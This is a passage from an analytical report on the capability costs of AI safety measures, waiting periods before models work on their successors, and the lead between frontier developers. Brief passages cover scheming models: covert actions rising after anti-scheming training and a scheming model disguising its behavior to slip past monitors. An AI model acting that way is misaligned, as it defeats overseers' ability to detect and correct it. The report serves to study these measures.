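Whether the loop becomes self-sustaining may depend on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing and which results are real. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to separate two kinds of taste. One is skill at finding small experiments whose gains survive at full scale, which a company can check and therefore train. The other is skill at telling whether a better score means a better system, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work by June 2027. If AI improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. This one uncertain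 assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, far more than any penalty in the example above.

### Waiting periods

Most safety methods slow research as a side effect, but a waiting period does so deliberately by keeping a newly trained model out of the work on its successors for a set time. During that time, the developer can still sell the model and use it for safety research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include such a speed limit so that AI can't build its own successors without people involved. He suggests a period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, and it may lengthen that period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to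 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The AI Futures Project would go much further. Its best guess is that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, ideally with exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring.

The two-developer example shows how these rules work. A company that waits w months does its research with a model that lacks the last w months of improvement. If it makes v units of progress a month, the model is w × v units behind, and since 24 units of progress add 1 to a model's help, the company loses w × v / 24 units of help each month. Its pace is therefore

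v = (pace without waiting) / (1 + w / 24)

A 60-day wait slows the company by about 8 percent, or nearly a month a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait slows it by about a week a year. The formula is less exact for nine months, because the pace changes so much during the wait, but the slowdown is around a quarter, or three months a year. A waiting period is therefore a recurring penalty, even though people describe it as a fixed number of days.

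More detailed modelling gives results of the same order. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than the waits because the company waits again with every new model.

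Critics think the proposed periods are too short. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add far less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that the loop needs six more generations of Claude to finish, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

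The AI Futures Project compares its nine-month rule with limits on the share of compute that companies may spend on capabilities research. In its modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress while models are weak and forces slower progress once they are strong. The rule also has a larger effect if AI research would otherwise speed up quickly. People who doubt that this will happen have a reason to accept the rule, because it would slow progress only a little if they are right.

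The rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exempting safety work would give companies an incentive to label ordinary research as safety, and the AI Futures Project favors dropping the exemptions if companies abuse them. A company could adopt the rule alone, as Anthropic has, but it would fall a little further behind its rivals each year, whereas a law would slow all the companies it covered.

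### Why some of the lost time comes back

These calculations may overstate the loss, because they assume that a company's pace depends only on how good its models are. The pace also depends on chips, which companies keep adding while their research is slow or stopped. So a developer that resumes after a pause has more computing power than its rival had at the same level of capability.

Suppose, at the other extreme, that chips alone set the pace. A company that stops all research for a while must later make up the progress it missed, but it does so at a faster rate:

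delay remaining = length of pause × (pace at the time of the pause / pace later)

ronbodkin's model, like the AI Futures Project's, has compute growing by about 180 percent a year, or 2.8 times. If research sped up in proportion, a pause of six weeks would amount to a delay of only about 15 days a year later, and five or six days the year after that. If the pace depended only on the quality of the models, the whole six weeks would remain. The real figure is probably somewhere between the two, and it should move towards the full six weeks as AI does more of the research.

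Most research also continues during a pause in large training runs. People can run small experiments, test better algorithms and use what they learn in the next big run. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true delay is slightly longer. During a waiting period, research continues with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

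Some of the recovered time would come from preparation. The AI Futures Project expects companies under a temporary pause to generate training data for later use, and people would keep making models cheaper to run. The project also worries about "dry tinder", its term for the computing power that an international agreement would leave unused. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use all of that compute for research at once, and progress could be very fast.

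## How large are the penalties measured for safety measures so far?

The examples above used invented losses, such as 3 index points or 25 percent more compute. Researchers have measured real losses, but mostly for safety techniques that make a model more helpful or prevent misuse. They have much less data on techniques against scheming.

### Measures that cost little or improve the product

Anthropic researchers measured the capability penalty early on, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They gave language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, apparently because it confused them. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote somewhat better code with it, though they did slightly worse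 on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The prompt would fill most of the text these models could read at once, but the researchers found that they could instead train a model to behave as if the prompt were there.

Those measurements concern prompting. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports how much computation it took to train on human preferences. Aligning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That is less than 2 percent extra, or under three days of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Raters preferred the aligned model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time.

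The repair described earlier, mixing some pretraining text back in, raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Penalizing the model more heavily for diverging from GPT-3, a simpler repair, never fully restored the reading scores and made the model worse at what the raters wanted.

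The three days leave out nearly all of the nine-month delay described earlier, because almost none of that time was computation.

Newer work builds safety into pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that started receiving safety-related training data at different points in pretraining. The data had minimal effect on standard benchmark scores. The models that got it earliest scored slightly higher on average, which the paper attributes to the quality of the synthetic text. With one method of generating answers, the models that got the data early refused a few more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful. These results suggest a capability penalty of about zero months.

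Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 percent relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

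"Kept their useful abilities" is hard to convert into months. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a better way to state the loss. The researchers train ordinary models with different amounts of compute and plot how the error falls as compute rises. They can then read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to do only as well as the filtered one:

relative compute = (compute of the equally good ordinary model) / (compute of the filtered model)

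If the ratio is 0.95, filtering has wasted 5 percent of the compute, and k in the effective compute formula is 1/0.95. The paper also found that deleting individual words or word fragments removes fewer wanted abilities than deleting whole documents.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports its results as compute penalties. Its method steers what a model learns about biology into a set of parameters that the developer can later delete. The method wasted 5 percent of the compute on general knowledge, equal to about a week of progress, and 38 percent on subjects close to biology, or 2.1 months. The paper also tested two ordinary data filters. The strict one wasted 67 percent on subjects close to biology, or 4.9 months, but gained 15 percent on general knowledge, worth about half a month, presumably because the compute that no longer went into biology went into everything else.

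These conversions assume that the percentages would hold in a much larger training run. Even so, a single average would be misleading, because the strict filter would give a programmer a slightly better model but give a medical researcher one only as capable as a model from five months ago.

Filtering also has a penalty that test scores don't measure. A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version for vetted biologists has to train a second model, which Anthropic calls prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Giving each model half of a fixed amount of compute would set both back by about three months. The 5 percent loss from the removable-parameter method looks small by comparison.

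### Safety training for models that reason

The most alarming figures come from a small experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open-weight model that others had already trained to reason, and trained it further to refuse harmful requests. They tried two sets of 1,000 examples. One paired each harmful request with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, and the other contained long reasoning before the answer.

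Before the safety training, the model averaged 63.4 percent on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of harmful questions. Training on the short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy fell to 32.5 percent. The model from which s1.1-32B was made had scored 40.8 percent, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. Training on the longer examples reduced accuracy only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the harmful questions.

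On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 58.6 percent to 51.5 percent with the long examples and 35.4 percent with the short ones. If the test's steepness were 1, the S-curve formula would convert these losses into setbacks of six and 21 months. Neither figure is reliable, because nobody has shown that the steepness is 1, and the training took ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so the losses mostly reflect the crude recipe. On the mathematics contest AIME, accuracy fell from 40 to 30 percent with the long examples, a difference of three questions out of thirty.

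The penalty also varied widely between models. A similar model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point on GPQA with the long examples, perhaps because those examples came from a related model and resembled its own reasoning. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and became no safer.

Later papers treat the tax as something that better methods can reduce. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce it, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and picks training examples of moderate difficulty. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so the tax is zero if performance doesn't drop. That definition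 is a little generous, since a developer could have used the same compute to improve the model's reasoning.

These measurements all concern refusing harmful requests, which a model can learn without becoming more honest. The closest case for scheming would be the anti-scheming training of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But neither OpenAI's announcement nor Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives a figure for the training's effect on the models' abilities, so there is nothing to convert.

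The experiment does point to one possible penalty, which is extra training time. When the researchers went on to train o4-mini for other skills, such as programming, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, still far below the original 8.7 percent, and the model began to treat the rules more as suggestions. A developer who keeps improving a model may therefore have to repeat the safety training or mix it into all the other training, which would take extra time in each round.

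### Safeguards that run alongside the model

Some safety measures add a second system that checks a model's conversations, without changing the model. Anthropic has published the penalties it measured for two generations of such classifiers, which look for attempts to get help with weapons. The prototype blocked attacks well but used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The improved first generation increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

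The successor adds about 1 percent, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains the saving. A very cheap check reuses calculations that the model has already made and screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to a more expensive classifier. The average overhead is then

overhead = (cost of the cheap check) + (share of exchanges flagged) × (cost of the expensive check)

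If the expensive check added 50 percent and the first one flagged one exchange in fifty, the second term would come to 1 percent.

These penalties apply when a model runs, so they should be converted to time using the rate at which chips get cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, a 23.7 percent penalty takes 6.4 months to offset and a 1 percent penalty takes about nine days. The larger penalty is more than double the 10 percent that *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggested might be prohibitive, and the smaller is far below it. About a year of research reduced a serious commercial handicap to a negligible one, which is the best evidence so far for reducing the tax instead of persuading developers to accept it.

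This low overhead may not carry over to monitoring for scheming. The lightweight check works because a request for help with a weapon looks different from a request for help with homework. A scheming model has a reason to make its behavior look ordinary, and if a monitor has to read everything closely, the overhead stays near that of the compute-heavy check.

Classifiers also impose a penalty beyond the compute they use, because they sometimes keep customers from using the model they paid for. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted users. Fable's classifiers redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on its answers), to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The two versions give outsiders something close to a matched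 pair, which they almost never see.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 score nearly the same on most tests. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's documents, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 80.0 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, and both scored 85.0 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line window, Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Fable 5 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7. On that test, Fable 5's safeguards removed 70 percent of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

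Independent testers also found that the penalty varies widely by task, so it would be very different for a biologist and a programmer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14 percent on the overall index of Vals AI, a testing company, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered the score only to 74.92 percent. But on GPQA, the same change lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

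Converting these differences into months would be a mistake, because the model has not lost any ability. Most customers lose no capability, and a minority gets an older model. The safeguards do not slow Anthropic's research either, since its own protein designers worked with Mythos 5. Anthropic also requires customers of both models to let it keep their data for 30 days, a drawback that cannot be converted into months at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests rather than expose its secret questions.

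| Safety measure | Comparison | Measured cost | In months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences (2022) | InstructGPT with GPT-3 | under 2% more training compute | 0.1 |
| Safety data early in pretraining (2026) | same models without it | minimal, sometimes a gain | about 0 |
| Removable biology knowledge (2025) | ordinary training, general knowledge | 5% of compute wasted | 0.2 |
| Removable biology knowledge (2025) | ordinary training, subjects near biology | 38% of compute wasted | 2.1 |
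| Strict data filter (2025) | ordinary training, general knowledge | 15% gain | gain of 0.6 |
| Strict data filter (2025) | ordinary training, subjects near biology | 67% of compute wasted | 4.9 |
| Refusal training, short examples (2025) | s1.1-32B before and after | accuracy 63.4% to 32.5% | no fair conversion |
| Refusal training, long examples (2025) | s1.1-32B before and after | accuracy 63.4% to 56.3% | no fair conversion |
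| Anti-scheming training (2025) | o3 and o4-mini before and after | no figure in the announcements | unknown |
| First misuse classifiers (2025) | Claude without them | 23.7% more run-time compute | 6.4, through cheaper chips |
| Second misuse classifiers (2026) | Claude without them | about 1% more run-time compute | 0.3, through cheaper chips |
| Fable 5's safeguards (2026) | Mythos 5 | 0 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks | no fair conversion |

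The training figures in the table assume that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If it grew 30-fold a year, they would be about a fifth smaller.

### Restrictions on training itself

Most of the measures that researchers propose against scheming are not in the table. They restrict how a developer trains a model, and there are few public measurements of the resulting capability penalty at commercial scale.

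Research figures mentioned by Kahn suggest that banning looped designs, which reason without writing, would carry a penalty equal to a delay of three to ten months. Google DeepMind found a gain from limiting reinforcement learning on final outcomes in its two-step programming task, but that result is weak evidence about a model that works on its own for a day.

OpenAI's way of keeping reasoning legible is to use a smaller model that thinks for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to run time. If each answer took twice the compute, the developer would face the 21-month wait for cheaper chips calculated earlier. A smaller model may also fail at the hardest problems however long it thinks.

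As a very rough estimate of the worst case, suppose that outcome-based reinforcement learning explains the entire speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index since April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and that one developer gives it up completely. Each year, that developer would make as much progress as its rivals make in about 6.4 months, so it would fall about 5.6 months further behind.

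The true figure is probably much lower, because other things also improved after April 2024 and none of the proposals would abolish this kind of training. The calculation mainly shows that restricting training can impose a recurring penalty far larger than that of any classifier or data filter.

Small experiments can't settle the matter, because a penalty may grow with scale. Suppose an ordinary model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is its training compute, and a restricted model's error falls more slowly, in proportion to C^(−b). The extra compute that the restricted model needs is then

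k ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is 90 percent of a, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies k by 1.26 and adds about a month to the developer's lag. If compute grows 5-fold a year, the lag grows by a month roughly every year and a half. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a flatter slope, but in the subject the researchers were trying to suppress, where a flatter slope is desirable. We don't know whether a restriction against scheming would flatten the slope for abilities that customers want. A developer could find out before committing to a large run by training several small models with the restriction and several without it, then comparing the slopes.

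The published numbers also have a selection effect. Companies measure the penalties from safety measures they have adopted or hope to adopt, and a method that ruins a model in an early test rarely gets its own paper. Huang and colleagues, who work at a university, are an exception.

A delay of a few weeks is a fair summary of the penalty for preference training and some protections against misuse. For restrictions on training, the available evidence is compatible with a gain, a one-off delay of most of a year, or a lag that grows by several months every year. A developer with a six-month lead could easily accept the first but would lose its lead under either of the others. Averaging the penalties in the table would therefore be misleading.

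## How far apart are the leading developers and their followers?

Whether a developer can afford any of these delays depends on its lead. Most people measure a lead by starting from the rival's newest model and counting back to the date on which the leader first reached the same score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates the lag as

lag = D − T

where D is the date on which the rival released its model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60, though, so the 3.4 months describe how old GLM-5.2's abilities were.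 Z.ai might need longer than that to reach 60.

The time gap between two developers is easy to calculate from the dates when their models reached the same capability, but those dates are unreliable. Companies release models intermittently and keep some of them private. Developers also train for particular tests, and a rival can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another.

Google's record shows the effect of the jumps. In Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, has 155.1 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed that level on 5 February, so Google was two weeks behind. Google had no higher score by mid-June, so its lag had grown to more than four months.

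Tiny differences in score can change the estimated lag just as much. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in November, and Anthropic first passed 150 with Opus 4.6 the following February. Anthropic was 3.6 months behind OpenAI if 149.6 counts as a match, and six months behind if it doesn't. The index's margin of error is several times larger than that 0.4-point difference.

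Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because outsiders can only date models they can test. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. To outsiders, Anthropic seemed to match OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro only in June, seven weeks late. If the February model was nearly as good as the one Anthropic sold in June, Anthropic was actually about two months ahead.

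Even ordinary releases come some time after training. Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. The model went on sale in June 2024, so the gap was two to five months. A company that tests for longer before release will look further behind than it is.

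### The leading American companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026. Half of them led for about seven weeks or less, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Seven weeks is not the typical lead of one company over another, since the model that takes first place often comes from the company that already held it. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed on top for more than six months in a row. It led again from December 2025 until at least June 2026, with four successive models.

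OpenAI did not have a six-month lead during those months either. GPT-5.2 Pro set a new high on 11 December, which Anthropic matched after 1.8 months and Google after 2.3. Anthropic took 2.8 months to match GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, and about a month and a half to come within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. By these dates, OpenAI led its two closest rivals by six weeks to three months.

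Which model leads can depend on when Epoch AI estimated the scores, because it fits them all together and a new benchmark result can shift an old model's score. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the news site ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the scores Epoch AI used for its study of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI has since revised both scores, and Fable 5 leads again, 162.5 to 161.7. By the late May scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model in the world when it was released, but by the June scores it was never the best.

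The most recent gap was in September, when GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by nearly two months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so OpenAI may no longer have that lead.

Amodei said on 30 November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report published by the television station WPXI. He has a reason to describe the race as close, since he runs one of the companies and was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. But Epoch AI's scores support his description for OpenAI, Anthropic and, until February, Google.

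They do not support his claim for every American company. Meta's Muse Spark reached 154.6 in April 2026, almost four months after OpenAI passed that score. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, also from April, scored 148.9, which OpenAI had passed by August 2025 at the latest. xAI was therefore at least eight months behind, about as far as the leading Chinese companies.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, or about 7 index points. It repeated the study for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

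The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI found the most recent leading model that the best available open-weight model had caught up with. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score higher than the leader, the lag rose to six months.

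Converting the points to time gives an even longer lag. At 14 points a year, 8 points equal almost seven months, and the 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points equals six to nine months. Four months is closer to a lower bound than a best estimate. Epoch AI notes that its figure may be too small because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

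The estimated lags for Chinese developers are longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The open-weight and Chinese comparisons used to involve different companies, because American developers such as Meta also published strong open-weight models. Now the followers are almost the same in both. In the June scores, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 152.7, and the best closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, had 153.2, which puts them about two weeks apart. Most of the difference between the four-month open-weight lag and the seven-month Chinese lag must therefore come from the method.

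DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, is a good example because at least three parties have estimated how far it trails the leading models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, ran it on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI scored all the models on one scale, using a formula much like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the leading models.

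On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. But DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper to a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

CAISI's longer estimate of the lag comes largely from tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On the public test SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 81 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. On one of the public mathematics tests, V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

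*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's four-month gap would give almost eight months, about the same as CAISI's estimate. The post also notes that testing open models through outside hosting companies can overstate the gap if the hosted version is degraded. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on chips it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results.

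### The same model with several lags

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails the leading models vary widely by method. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. Artificial Analysis's index gives a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds it similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software), a lag of four months. By Epoch AI's June scores, with no allowance for near misses, it was almost seven months behind.

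None of these estimates is wrong, because they measure different things. Z.ai is especially far behind in programming, where its GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the four-month-old Opus 4.6. On GPQA, a science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, the same as the much newer Opus 4.8, because the test has become too easy to separate strong models. An index that includes many easy tests will make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

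The lag is also longer on longer tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. This puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute measured for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro also matched older closed systems in these tests.

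Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 did not continue the trend. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index in October. On a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. UK AISI and Epoch AI use different tasks, so these figures can't show whether the lag is growing. The CFR article suggests the lag may be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up their next models.

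Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, repeats the pattern of V4 Pro. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It did worse in tests by the UK and US governments. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing an exploit, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models succeeded in about 20. UK AISI and CAISI had few tests to work with and did not convert these scores into a lag in months.

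The gap in cyber capability is even wider when restricted models are included. On the exploit-writing benchmark in CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, scored 57 percent.

Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lower end agrees with CAISI's tests. The upper end may reflect Anthropic models that outsiders can't test, though he did not explain how he arrived at it.

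### The margins in one table

| Who trails whom | Date | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next leading model behind the last, any company | Feb 2024 to June 2026 | time at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index | median about 7 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic behind OpenAI | Dec 2025 to June 2026 | dates of matching index scores | 1.5 to 3 months | calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
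| Anthropic behind OpenAI | Sept 2026 | 2 index points | under 2 months | calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| American companies behind one another | Nov 2026 | Amodei's judgment | rarely more than a few months | WPXI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | index, lenient matching | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Jan to May 2026 | index, lenient matching | 4 months | Epoch AI |
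| Open-weight behind closed | Jan to May 2026 | index, strict matching | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | July 2026 | cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Oct 2026 | cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American | since 2023 | index | average 7 months, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | May 2026 | nine benchmarks, some unpublished | 8 months | CAISI |
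| GLM-5.2 behind American models | July 2026 | overall benchmarks | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models | July 2026 | cyber tasks | 4 months | CAISI |
| Chinese behind American | Nov 2026 | Amodei's judgment | rarely more than 6 to 12 months | WPXI |

The best estimate is that the strongest Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading models by six to eight months in overall ability. The shorter estimates come from public tests, single skills or lenient criteria for matching a leading model.

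### What a penalty would do to each leader

The next table assumes that one company accepts a one-off penalty while its rivals carry on as before. It also assumes that OpenAI starts two months ahead of Anthropic, as in September, and six to eight months ahead of the best Chinese and open-weight models.

| Company and rival | No penalty | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against Anthropic | 2 ahead | 1 ahead | 1 behind | 4 behind |
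| Anthropic against OpenAI | 2 behind | 3 behind | 5 behind | 8 behind |
| OpenAI against Chinese and open-weight models | 6 to 8 ahead | 5 to 7 ahead | 3 to 5 ahead | 0 to 2 ahead |
| Anthropic against Chinese and open-weight models | 4 to 6 ahead | 3 to 5 ahead | 1 to 3 ahead | level to 2 behind |

A one-month penalty changes nobody's rank. With a three-month penalty, OpenAI loses first place, but both OpenAI and Anthropic stay ahead of their Chinese rivals. With a six-month penalty, the company that accepts it loses most or all of its lead over models that anyone can download. If Fable 5.2 has put Anthropic in front, the first two rows swap places, but a three-month penalty is still larger than any recent lead either company has had over the other.

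Google had a smaller lead in the June scores, at 1.9 points, or 1.6 months of progress, over Qwen3.7-Max from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Google had first passed that model's score six months before Alibaba did, but it had gained little since, so a three-month penalty in June would have put it behind Alibaba.

Ranks understate the commercial loss from a delay, because even a short one hurts a company that stays in the lead. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that developers recoup a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If a model would have led for the median seven weeks and its rivals don't change their plans, releasing it a month late cuts its time in the lead by about three fifths.

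The table also assumes that rivals' progress is independent of the leader's. If followers depend on copying the leader, a leader that delays for safety would slow them too, and would keep more of its lead over them than the table implies.

The table has no column for recurring penalties. In the worst case given earlier, giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning would set a developer back 5.6 months each year. At that rate, OpenAI would lose its two-month lead over Anthropic in a little over four months, and its lead over Chinese and open-weight models in 13 to 17 months.

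## What do models of a technology race predict that developers will pay?

A developer's lead limits how large a penalty it can accept and still come first. How much it will accept also depends on the value of being first, how dangerous it thinks its own systems are, and what it expects its rivals to do. Race models describe this choice mathematically. Each developer divides its effort between speed and safety, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

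### Leads and hostility

Much of the work on AI races follows *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, each team chooses once how careful to be, and the value of finishing first reduces its incentive to take care.

Suppose two teams are racing, and the leader is L months ahead and spends d months on safety. The chance of avoiding a disaster rises in proportion to d. Each team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e measures the hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

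The follower can win by spending slightly less than d − L months on safety, but its system is then more dangerous than the leader's would have been. It prefers to lose as long as

d × (1 − e) ≥ d − L, which gives d ≤ L / e

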